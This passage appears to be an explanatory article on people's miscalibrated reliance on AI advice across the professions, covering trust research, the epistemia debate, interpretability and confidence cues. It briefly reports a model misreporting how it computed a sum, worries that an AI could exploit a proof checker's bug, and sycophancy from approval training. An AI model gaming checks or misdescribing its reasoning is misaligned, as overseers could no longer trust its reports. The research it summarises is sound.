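# Miscalibrated reliance on AI judgement in education, healthcare, law, finance and journalism

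## What does it mean to delegate judgement to an AI system, and when is trust calibrated?

Miscalibrated reliance on artificial intelligence is a mismatch between how much people rely on a system's answers and how often those answers are right. It leads people to act on wrong answers and reject right ones. Researchers who work with pilots, ships' crews and plant operators have studied the problem for decades. It now arises in teaching, healthcare, law, finance and journalism because large language models (LLMs), the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary prose. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 usage data in which about 30% of ChatGPT messages related to paid work.

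Plenty of work is safe to hand over to an AI system. Adding up a column of figures is calculation, and anyone who repeats the procedure gets the same total. Finding the text of a statute is retrieval, and the reader can check the source. Judgement means weighing evidence about a particular case when the rules allow more than one answer, such as deciding whether a patient's chest pain calls for a scan or whether a precedent covers a contract. Most jobs mix the three. Preparing a tax return, for example, involves arithmetic, but it can also require someone to judge whether a trip was for business.

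Delegating judgement means letting a system settle a question of that kind, whether or not a person formally signs off. Sometimes the delegation is official, as when a lender lets a scoring program refuse small loans without an employee looking at the file. More often it is unofficial, as when a doctor reads a treatment recommendation that an LLM drafted, changes a word and signs it, so that the decision is formally the doctor's. Under the EU's AI Act, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems in a form that helps human overseers keep in mind how easily people come to rely on the output without thinking, or to rely on it too much. The Act calls this automation bias and draws particular attention to systems that make recommendations for a person to decide on.

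### How a language model produces an answer

An LLM is a very large network of simple processing units with adjustable connections between them. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers pre-train the network by running billions or trillions of examples through it over weeks or months. For text, the network predicts what comes next, and after each wrong prediction an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly to bring the next prediction closer. The resulting base model can continue almost any passage plausibly. No step in pre-training checks whether a sentence is true, but the model still produces true statements because learning many facts helps it predict text.

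Developers then refine the base model by training it further on chosen examples and rewarding outputs that human raters prefer. For mathematics and computer code, they can also reward outputs that pass an automatic check. Such checks are much harder to devise for a diagnosis or the reading of a contract, where the answer raters prefer may not be the correct one. The refined model answers a question by generating one word or piece of a word at a time, each depending on everything before it. Many current models first write out intermediate steps, which helps a good deal on hard problems. Bengio and colleagues show the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without the intermediate steps answered "sugar cube" and justified each line of the riddle, explaining that a white cube looks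 dark once it is in the coffee. A model that worked through the clues answered "coffee bean". The wrong answer was as fluent as the right one. Researchers call plausible but false or unsupported content a hallucination. The definitions below do not depend on whether any of this amounts to comprehension, which is disputed.

A search engine returns documents, each with an author and a date, and leaves the reader to weigh them. A classifier, such as a program that reads mammograms, returns a score on one fixed question, so a hospital can run it on a thousand old cases and count the mistakes. An LLM returns a finished answer to whatever the user asked, and the weighing appears to be already done. Products like ChatGPT can also search the web and supply links, which makes them somewhat more like search engines, but the reader still sees the conclusion first. This seems to change behaviour more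 than average results. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on how people search for information with chatbots, cites experiments in which people using LLMs and people using web search scored about the same on average. In another experiment it cites, people who answered medical questions with access to AI checked facts significantly less and did worse.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

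The vocabulary for describing reliance on AI comes from research on automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished four terms: use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped. They trace it mostly to false alarms, which operators learn to ignore when designers set an alarm without considering the base rate, meaning how common the dangerous condition is. Abuse is a manager's decision to automate a function without due regard for how the people left around it will perform. Later writers use that term less, but it remains useful because a clinic that allows thirty seconds to approve each AI draft has largely determined how much its doctors will rely on the drafts.

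Seven years later, Lee and See's *Trust in automation* drew the distinction that most later research uses. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, what she does with the system's output. Her beliefs about the system influence her trust, and her trust influences whether she intends to rely on it, but circumstances can stop her from acting on that intention. An operator may trust a machine, for example, but have no time to engage it. *Trust in automation* describes cases of both too much reliance and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the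 benefit.

Lee and See define calibrated trust as trust that matches what a system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust falls short of them. Lee and See add two refinements that matter a great deal for LLMs. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes better performance from worse. When resolution is poor, a large drop in the system's capability barely changes the person's trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A lawyer with specific trust might accept an AI assistant's summary of a deposition she has in front of her but look up every case it cites. If she simply trusted the assistant "about 80%", her trust would have no specificity, even if the assistant were right 80% of the time.

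Overreliance is accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, also count delegating a task that nobody should have delegated as overreliance, and they stress that people seldom mean to offload responsibility. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. People can also overrely without this bias, because they lack information that would expose the error.

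Trust governs reliance only loosely, so researchers cannot measure reliance with a questionnaire alone. Jones and colleagues had psychology students discuss five questions with an LLM that argued for assigned answers. In one group, the model argued for the wrong answer on the first four questions, and the students learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 61% still switched to the model's answer. Afterwards they rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. The set-up favoured the model, which was instructed to persuade. The last question was also one each student felt unsure about, and the model was right on it for about half of them. Guessing alone would have produced roughly 40% switching. Even so, most students followed the model although they had seen its errors and marked it down for them.

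Other evidence supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students told interviewers that AI systems hallucinate and reason shallowly, but still relied on them heavily because they were more accessible and anonymous than a human expert. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, stated trust correlated with following the AI's advice at r = .425 across all groups combined, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. Within the separate experimental groups the correlation was negative, so even the combined figure is somewhat doubtful.

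### Counting responses to advice

Researchers can measure reliance better by observing what people do with advice that the researchers know to be right or wrong. Suppose a professional receives 100 pieces of advice, 80 right and 20 wrong, and accepts 76 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 76 | 4 (underreliance) | 80 |
| Advice wrong | 15 (overreliance) | 5 (errors caught) | 20 |
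| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

Her overreliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and her underreliance is 4 out of 80, or 5%. Her detection rate, the share of the system's errors that she catches, is 5 out of 20, or 25%. If she finds the right answer whenever she rejects a wrong one, her review corrects five errors and introduces four. She then ends with 81 correct results, compared with 80 if she had signed everything unread.

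A single figure for trust or acceptance wouldn't show this. She accepts 91% of the advice, but so would a colleague who accepted all 80 right answers and 11 wrong ones, or one who accepted 71 right answers and all 20 wrong ones. Under the same assumption, the first colleague would finish with 89 correct answers and the second with 71. Matching the acceptance rate to the system's accuracy doesn't help either. Someone who accepts 80 of the 100 answers at random will on average take 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, which is an overreliance of 80% and an underreliance of 20%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on the subject, similarly concludes that a high trust rating on a questionnaire doesn't show whether people can tell good advice from bad.

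The table leaves out what the person thought before seeing the advice. If she was already wrong and the system agreed with her, she didn't give up a correct answer by accepting its advice. Schemmer and colleagues proposed a stricter count in 2023, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out. It defines overreliance as abandoning a correct first answer for wrong advice, and its counterpart as sticking to a wrong first answer when the advice was right. Ten of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use this approach and ten use the simpler table, so percentages from different papers often measure different things. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), in which teams answered questions with help from two AI systems, reports overreliance in 1.7% of the cases where the humans were initially correct. The rate rose above 10% when both systems agreed on a wrong answer. The 1.7% can't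 be compared with the 75% above, which is a share of the system's errors.

A deeper objection comes from Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. The usual definition of appropriate reliance, accept when right and reject when wrong, runs together how much a person relies and how well she can tell which advice to take. They define the level of reliance only over disagreements:

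reliance level = Pr(final decision follows the AI, given that the AI's recommendation differs from the person's own)

The appropriate level of reliance is the one a perfectly rational person would choose with the same information. When someone does worse than that rational person would, the shortfall consists of reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

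A person can follow the best available policy and still show 100% overreliance on the two-by-two table. Suppose she and a system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, the system is right on 70, and nothing in the cases hints at which 70. Her best policy is to follow the system every time, which gets 70 right but also means following it on all 30 questions it gets wrong. If she instead tried to match her reliance to the system's accuracy by following it on 70 questions chosen at random, she would expect to get only 58 right (49 where she followed it and 9 where she did not). Telling her to be more sceptical would therefore make her results worse. She needs a way to tell the system's right answers from its wrong ones, such as a source she can open or a second test. This calculation treats every error as equally bad, and the best policy changes when some mistakes do far more harm than others.

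The plain table is still useful because it shows how many errors got past the reviewer, which is what a patient or client will care about, but it does not show that the reviewer was careless.

### What the five professions share

Patients rely on a doctor's diagnosis because they cannot check it themselves. Clients likewise cannot check a legal opinion or a pension plan, many parents cannot check a grade, and most readers cannot check a report from a country they have never visited. Lee and See note that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the role. Because this kind of trust depends on the professional's title, it does not change when an LLM takes over part of the work, and the client may never learn that this happened.

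Mistakes in this work are serious and sometimes irreversible. Ibrahim and colleagues list an unsafe treatment plan, a court brief citing six non-existent cases, and a possible market crash if many trading systems react alike to one misread news item. A wrong grade can keep a student out of a course of study, and a false report can ruin someone's reputation before it is corrected.

A person also answers for the result, by signing the prescription or the filing, or through a byline. *What is wrong with automation bias* (2026), a philosophical paper, argues that deference to a system interferes with the operator's duty to exercise human judgement when the stakes are high. On that view, a doctor who signs a draft without thinking has failed the patient even when the draft is correct. But if the system is right more often than the doctor, a patient may well prefer the deference. A hospital that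 takes that position ought to say so and delegate formally, since otherwise the signature implies that the doctor checked the draft.

Despite the large literature, it is hard to establish how often professionals make the check. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or paid online workers, many of them working on tasks outside their expertise.

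## Do language models understand what they say, and does that settle whether to trust them?

A common argument against delegating judgement to a language model is that the model has no judgement. It can write something that reads like a diagnosis or a legal opinion, the argument goes, but it doesn't understand either, so nobody should trust it with such questions. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) makes this case in detail.

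### The case that models only simulate judgement

They picture the model's word-by-word writing as a walk. Every word in the vocabulary is a point, with arrows running between the points, and the model draws each next point at random from a probability distribution:

next word ~ P(word | all the text so far)

An answer is then a path from point to point. Quattrociocchi and colleagues stress that nothing in this procedure separates a true continuation from a false one, since the model draws both from the same distribution. The model produces a true sentence when the likely wording happens to match the facts, or when something outside the model, such as a search tool, constrains it. On this account, hallucination is the model's normal way of working. Larger models estimate the probabilities better, but they still don't check whether a claim is true.

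Quattrociocchi and colleagues then divide human judgement into seven stages, set a model's processing beside each, and find a "fault line" at every one.

| Fault line | A person | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | starts from perception and from other people | starts from text |
| Parsing | takes in a situation, with people and intentions in it | cuts a string into word pieces |
| Experience | remembers events and has an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | has statistical associations between words |
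| Motivation | has emotions and goals | has no aims of its own |
| Causality | reasons about causes and about what would have happened otherwise | relies on correlations |
| Metacognition | notices doubt and can withhold judgement | has no monitor of its own uncertainty and must produce an output |
| Value | has a stake in being right | bears no consequences |

They call the result epistemia, where plausible language replaces checking whether something is true. The user feels that she knows the answer but has not judged it herself. They distinguish epistemia from automation bias, which they say assumes a system that could at least in principle deserve trust. They also hold that epistemia "does not depend on error rates". In their view, something has gone wrong even when a doctor accepts a correct diagnosis from a model, because nobody weighed the evidence.

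The seven fault lines are different kinds of claims. A model clearly bears no consequences for a wrong diagnosis. Whether it has any causal model of the world is an empirical question. The evidence Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite is that performance fell sharply when researchers asked models about unfamiliar or hypothetical causes. This suggests that models are weak at causal reasoning, but it doesn't establish that they have no causal model. Experiments can also test whether models can monitor their own uncertainty.

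The picture of a walk between words also proves less than it seems to. Cabitza and Colombo (2026) object in *Beyond Epistemia* that the probabilities depend on the whole context and on representations the network builds up over many layers, rather than being fixed links between words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^470 different texts of 100 pieces. No table could hold a probability for each of them, so the model has to compute the probabilities, and the dispute is about what that computation involves. The formula can't settle this, because we could describe a doctor's referral letter the same way, as a series of words each with some probability given the words before it, and still not know whether she had examined the patient.

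### What the experiment on news outlets measured

The main experiment behind the idea is reported in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), which Quattrociocchi co-wrote. The team gave six LLMs the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news sites and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining the word. They compared the answers with the ratings of NewsGuard, an organisation whose expert raters apply published criteria. Each model agreed with NewsGuard on between 85% and 97% of the sites it rated unreliable. The models did worse on the sites it rated reliable. GPT-4o mini called 32% of these unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%, and the models made this mistake more often with right-leaning outlets than with others.

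Loru and colleagues then gave the models only web addresses instead of homepages. Gemini's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The models evidently based much of each rating on what they had learned about the outlet in training.

Fifty Italian adults without training in fact-checking each chose five of six criteria and ranked them. They then browsed the homepages of six Italian outlets, read up to two articles on each, and decided whether each outlet was reliable. Agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same steps. The comparison covers the 27 outlets whose pages the agents could download. Gemini flagged every outlet that NewsGuard considered unreliable, as would a program that called every outlet unreliable, but it also flagged 77% of the outlets that the people considered reliable. The people's verdicts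 bore no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's.

Gemini and the people both put factual accuracy first. Gemini also ranked transparency about ownership among its top three criteria, as a professional fact-checker might, while the people seldom chose it and gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. In this experiment, then, the people relied more than Gemini on the surface of the text. They were amateurs, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a trained editor would differ from a model.

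Loru and colleagues are cautious about what goes on inside a model, treating outputs "as a proxy" for the process and writing that models "may rely" on associations between words. Their data don't support a stronger claim. The keywords that the models gave to explain their ratings are also output, and a different ranking of criteria is compatible with many inner processes. The result with bare web addresses is better evidence, but an experienced editor shown only the name of a familiar newspaper would also rate it from memory. Researchers could separate memory from reading by putting one outlet's articles under another outlet's name and checking whether the rating followed the articles or the name.

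Quattrociocchi's own 2026 article for Scientific American, *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, is less careful. It describes an experiment with 50 people and six LLMs and concludes that a model "cannot represent truth in the first place". But only one model followed the same procedure as the people, and the experiment did not examine that model's internal workings.

### Evidence from inside the models

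Interpretability researchers study what models represent internally. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello using only lists of moves. They could read the position of the pieces from the network's internal activity, although its training data contained no boards. When they altered the activity to encode a different position, the predicted moves changed to fit that position. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found that true and false statements produced activity that differed along a consistent direction in the LLMs they studied. Shifting the activity along that direction made a model treat false statements as true. The statements were simple, such as which country a city is in, so the result falls far short of showing a general representation of truth, but it is evidence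 against the claim that models cannot represent truth at all.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have traced intermediate steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku's reasoning (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They prompted it for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Before the model answered "Austin", activity representing Texas arose inside it. When the researchers replaced that activity with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento", which an association between the words "Dallas" and "Austin" would not explain.

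The same research showed that a model's account of its reasoning can be false even when its answer is right. To add 36 and 59, the model used one pathway for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit, but when the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described carrying the one. This finding further weakens the keyword evidence in Loru and colleagues. It should also make doctors wary of treating the rationale given with an AI recommendation as a record of how the model produced it. The methods used in this research explain only some of the behaviour they are applied to, and a mechanism found for one kind of question may not operate for another.

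Some philosophers would go further and grant that a model's words have meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning Without Reference in Large Language Models*, argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which a model can acquire from text. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, suggest that a model's words may also refer to things in the world, through a connection inherited from the community whose sentences it was trained on. People can refer to things in a similar way. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he was talking about elms, because he belonged to a community whose use of the word traces back to the trees. Both positions are contested, and they are of limited help in deciding how far to rely on a system, because a model could refer to warfarin and still give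 a lethal dose.

### What machine-checked proofs add

In 2021 Bender and co-authors gave critics of language models the phrase "stochastic parrots". *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) explains that the phrase was meant to convey that grammatical, relevant text does not by itself show meaning or intent. Aaronson used the phrase ironically in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the day in November 2026 when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics.

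The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement. Several checking programs by different authors accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms.

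This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model only recombines familiar phrasing. The proof was not in any training text, and the checkers would have rejected it for a single invalid step. Defenders of the epistemia account can correctly reply that Lean did the verifying, which fits their concession that outside constraints can tie a model to the facts. But a checker only rejects bad steps, so something else has to produce the good ones, and trial and error with plausible wording would not get through 17 million lines.

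In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) makes a different objection, that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months and the AI could not have done it alone. That seems right about this proof, but it applies less well to the 377 results that OpenAI released in October 2026. Most of those came from a single prompt, according to Quanta reporting that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

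Mathematicians can accept the proof without trusting Claude because software checks it, but that kind of checking doesn't carry over easily to a clinic or a court. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that Lean sends every proof through a small trusted program called the kernel. Lean's developers also recommend checking proofs with independent programs, one of which Breitner wrote, in case the kernel has a bug. In 2026 some people worried that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem, though Breitner has not seen one do so unless someone asked it to. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". A doctor who asks an AI whether a biopsy can wait a month can't test the answer that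 way before the month is over.

### Understanding as responsibility

Several critics of Quattrociocchi accept his warning but disagree with him about where understanding lies. Celi (2026), in *Understanding Is Not in the Text*, agrees that models produce fluent language without access to the world. But he doubts that knowledge requires such access, because much of what people know comes from inference and from what others have written and accepted. Few doctors, for example, have personally observed over decades that smoking causes lung cancer. Celi argues that language models are new in separating the production of meaningful text from any commitment to its truth, and that understanding lies in taking responsibility for meaning.

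Cabitza and Colombo add that the seven fault lines compare unequal things. The person has colleagues, instruments, records and institutions that catch her mistakes, while the model is considered without its search tools, its users or the organisation around it. They agree that the model itself neither understands nor bears responsibility, but they would judge the whole practice in which people prompt it, check its output and act on it. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) likewise leaves meaning and responsibility with the human participants.

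This is more useful to a hospital or a law firm than a theory of machine minds, because it directs attention to who must answer for a text. But a doctor who signs an AI draft unread takes legal responsibility for it without understanding it any better. For responsibility to amount to understanding, it has to include being able to defend the content when someone challenges it, and that depends on what she checked.

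### From "it only predicts text" to "do not trust it"

Even if the critics are right that a model understands nothing, it doesn't follow that nobody should trust it, because reliability doesn't require understanding. A telescope does not perceive and a database does not remember, as Cabitza and Colombo point out, yet astronomers and librarians rely on both. Understanding doesn't guarantee reliability either, since a physician who fully understands pneumonia can miss it at the end of a night shift.

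A language model's reliability can be measured without settling whether it understands what it says. If a hospital runs a system on 1,000 past cases with known outcomes and it gets 950 right, its accuracy on cases of that kind is probably between 93.5% and 96.5%. Theories of understanding become relevant for other kinds of cases. If the 1,000 patients were all adults, the figure doesn't directly measure the system's accuracy on children, and guessing how it will do with them requires some idea of how it works. Quattrociocchi's article describes an imaginary doctor who has read millions of patient reports but has never encountered a body. Much of the unease about such a doctor comes from cases nobody has tested. We expect the doctor to make mistakes at the bedside because of something the reports leave out, and a good record on written cases would only partly reassure us.

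With people, a short examination supports a broad conclusion. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain why. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and those ways are predictable. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same manner, so a few questions expose the mistake. In their notation, an interpretation f is a rule that sorts every possible example into valid or invalid, f* is the correct rule, and F_h is the set of rules that people might actually hold. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which:

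if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers all the keystone questions about a concept correctly must understand it, because any human misunderstanding would lead to at least one wrong answer. The same inference fails for a language model that can misunderstand the concept in ways people don't. Such a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still apply the wrong rule elsewhere, which Mancoridis and colleagues call Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages.

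In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that it did not rhyme. The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked for an edit to an existing one. The paper gives a failure rate of 55% for sorting examples into valid and invalid, but on a scale where 100% means guessing, so the models got a little over a quarter of the answers wrong. When the researchers credited a model with a concept only if it had also sorted several examples correctly, its later performance was only modestly better.

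Mancoridis and colleagues claim that people would not fail in this way, but they support the claim with selected examples rather than a measured human comparison. Some of the tasks involved spotting psychological biases in Reddit posts, where many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy would miss it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates should not be read as estimates for the systems of late 2026.

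The logical point holds despite both objections. When a medical graduate passes a licensing examination, a hospital can infer a great deal about what the graduate can do on the ward. It can infer much less when a model passes the same examination, so it has to test the model on the ward's own tasks, including the ones that seem too easy to be worth testing.

Theories of what models are can at least suggest where to test them. For example, a model needs little more than a web address to rate an outlet, so it may be worth testing on outlets too new to have a reputation. But these theories deserve only modest confidence, because each has led to bad predictions. People who thought of models as parrots would not have expected the Riemann proof. GPT-4o also botched a rhyme it had just explained, which would have surprised anyone who thought it grasped rhyme as a poet does.

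### Right answers without reasons

The debate over epistemia combines two worries. The first is that people trust a system more than its reliability warrants, and counting errors can show whether they do. The second, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues care about most, is that people stop asking for reasons, which would remain a concern however accurate the system became.

They attribute this second harm to the models' architecture and deny that it is a "psychological quirk". In his *Scientific American* article, however, Quattrociocchi calls it "a flaw in people's interpretation of these models". The difference matters because people can learn to interpret a system better, whereas a flaw in the architecture would remain however careful the user was. The Riemann proof supports the second description. A language model produced it, and within a day dozens of people had compiled it and several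 programs had checked it. Whether anyone evaluates a model's output depends on the habits and incentives of the people who receive it. Fluent prose seems to weaken those habits, for reasons that psychologists have studied separately.

The proof also shows that an answer can be checked without being understood. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no paper for human readers and put the length of a written version at 60,000 pages. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true and have a complete proof, but they can't yet learn much from it.

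In the professions, knowing the reasons behind a correct answer has practical uses. If a laboratory reports that it mixed up a blood test, a doctor will reconsider a diagnosis only if she knows it rested on that test. A tenant who loses a case needs the judge's reasons to appeal, even if the ruling was correct. But people can't check everything, and Celi is right that most knowledge reaches us second-hand. A patient who takes a prescribed drug without reading the trials loses little, as long as the patient can ask someone who has read them.

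The reasons also don't have to describe how the model reached its answer, which it may misreport, as the addition example shows. The Riemann proof justifies its conclusion regardless of how Claude found it. Likewise, a recommendation to stop a drug is justified if the doctor can find the rising creatinine in the patient's record and the dosing limit in the guideline. She can check both without knowing what the model understands.

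## Why do people trust AI answers more than their accuracy warrants?

People who ask an AI system about something they don't know can't compare its answer with the truth, so they judge it by cues such as how sure it sounds and how well the system did last time. Both cues can mislead, and many people would rather avoid the effort of checking the answer properly.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments for *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. The 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle, and could reply that they didn't know. Some could consult a language model, which was nearly always wrong because the researchers had picked questions it got wrong. In the first experiment, people with the model declined to answer 6% of the time, compared with 36% for people without it.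 When no money was at stake, people with the model got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 75.9 out of 100 with the model and 29.6 without.

Relying on the model could have been sensible delegation even though its advice was wrong, because the participants had no way of knowing that the researchers had chosen the questions to defeat it. Confidence of about 75% would have been reasonable for a system that gets three in four film questions right. Marcoccia and colleagues disagree, arguing that delegation can't be sensible when the advice is wrong. Their experiment does show that little in the answers warned people that this system was different.

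### Confident wording

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, measured separately how often confidently worded answers are wrong and how often people rely on them. They had GPT-4o and two smaller Llama models answer 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each of five languages, and prompted them to include a phrase expressing certainty or doubt. When GPT-4o used a strong phrase, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% of the time in Mandarin. The smallest Llama model was wrong in 38% of its strongly worded English answers and 77% of its German ones.

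The researchers then recruited people fluent in English and one other language, 45 each for French, German and Japanese. These participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening words of an AI reply, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded openings about 65% of the time. Rathi and colleagues combine the two measurements:

overreliance risk = P(person relies, given strong wording) × P(answer is wrong, given strong wording)

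This gives 7.5% for GPT-4o in English, 11.7% for GPT-4o in Japanese, and 55% for the smallest Llama model in Japanese. These are rough estimates because the product mixes geography questions with error rates from other subjects.

Relying on 65% of confident answers isn't obviously too much, since GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time. Still, confident wording is a weak guide to accuracy. GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were only somewhat more accurate than its English answers overall, about 81% of which were right, and the Llama models were no more accurate when they sounded certain than when they hedged. People also relied on plain statements, with no phrase about certainty, even more than on emphatic ones. Models seldom include such phrases unprompted, so their ordinary answers already get the most trust.

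Hedging doesn't always prevent overreliance either. GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese. Perhaps they took the Japanese "I think" as ordinary politeness. A hospital that tests its warnings in English can't assume they will work in translation.

How cautious a model sounds also depends on what the user asks it for. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models released by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google six business scenarios in which the data showed a correlation but couldn't establish causation. The models withheld a causal conclusion in at least 92% of responses when asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for practical advice. When asked specifically for a recommendation or a rationale, they did so in one response out of 200. A short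 request to reconsider the causal relationships restored the caution in at least 71% of cases. So a manager who asks what to do may get far fewer warnings than a researcher who asks what the same figures mean. All six scenarios concerned companies adopting AI, so the pattern may not hold for, say, a doctor asking about a treatment.

### Long explanations

The effects of wording and length are easier to judge when the question and answer stay the same. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

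They used two measures. The first is calibration error, which groups answers by the confidence people had in them and compares that confidence with the share that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

Suppose someone gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being right, and 36 are right. She gives another 40 answers a 50% chance, and 20 are right. Her confidence is off by 0.3 for the first group and 0 for the second, so her calibration error is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.18. The second measure, discrimination, is the chance that she was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

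The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. Steyvers and colleagues call this difference the discrimination gap. They also found a calibration gap, meaning that people's calibration error was much larger than the models'. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated the answers' accuracy.

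The discrimination gap is the more troubling of the two. The researchers chose questions from across the range of the models' confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. People used to more accurate models would have looked overconfident on this set whatever they thought of the explanations. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't by itself explain why people could barely tell the right answers from the wrong ones, a problem Lee and See call poor resolution of trust.

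In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the certainty and length of the explanations. Each began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the median was 115 words for the long version, 34 for the short one and about nine for the barest, which gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were appropriately less confident when the model expressed doubt. Longer explanations made them more confident but did not help them spot errors, as discrimination was 0.54 with the long version and 0.57 with the barest.

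Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why models write persuasive explanations for answers to which they assign low confidence. The first is that developers train models on human preferences, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Bengio and colleagues likewise warn that training too hard for human approval can make models sycophantic. The second possible reason is that once a model has written an answer, the text most likely to follow is text that supports it. Nobody has established how much each contributes, but either would make the explanation a poor guide to whether the answer is correct.

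When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed, but the participants' own answers did not improve. Knowing that an answer is doubtful mainly helps people who can find a better one, and most participants lacked the knowledge to do so. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

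### What one success suggests about the next

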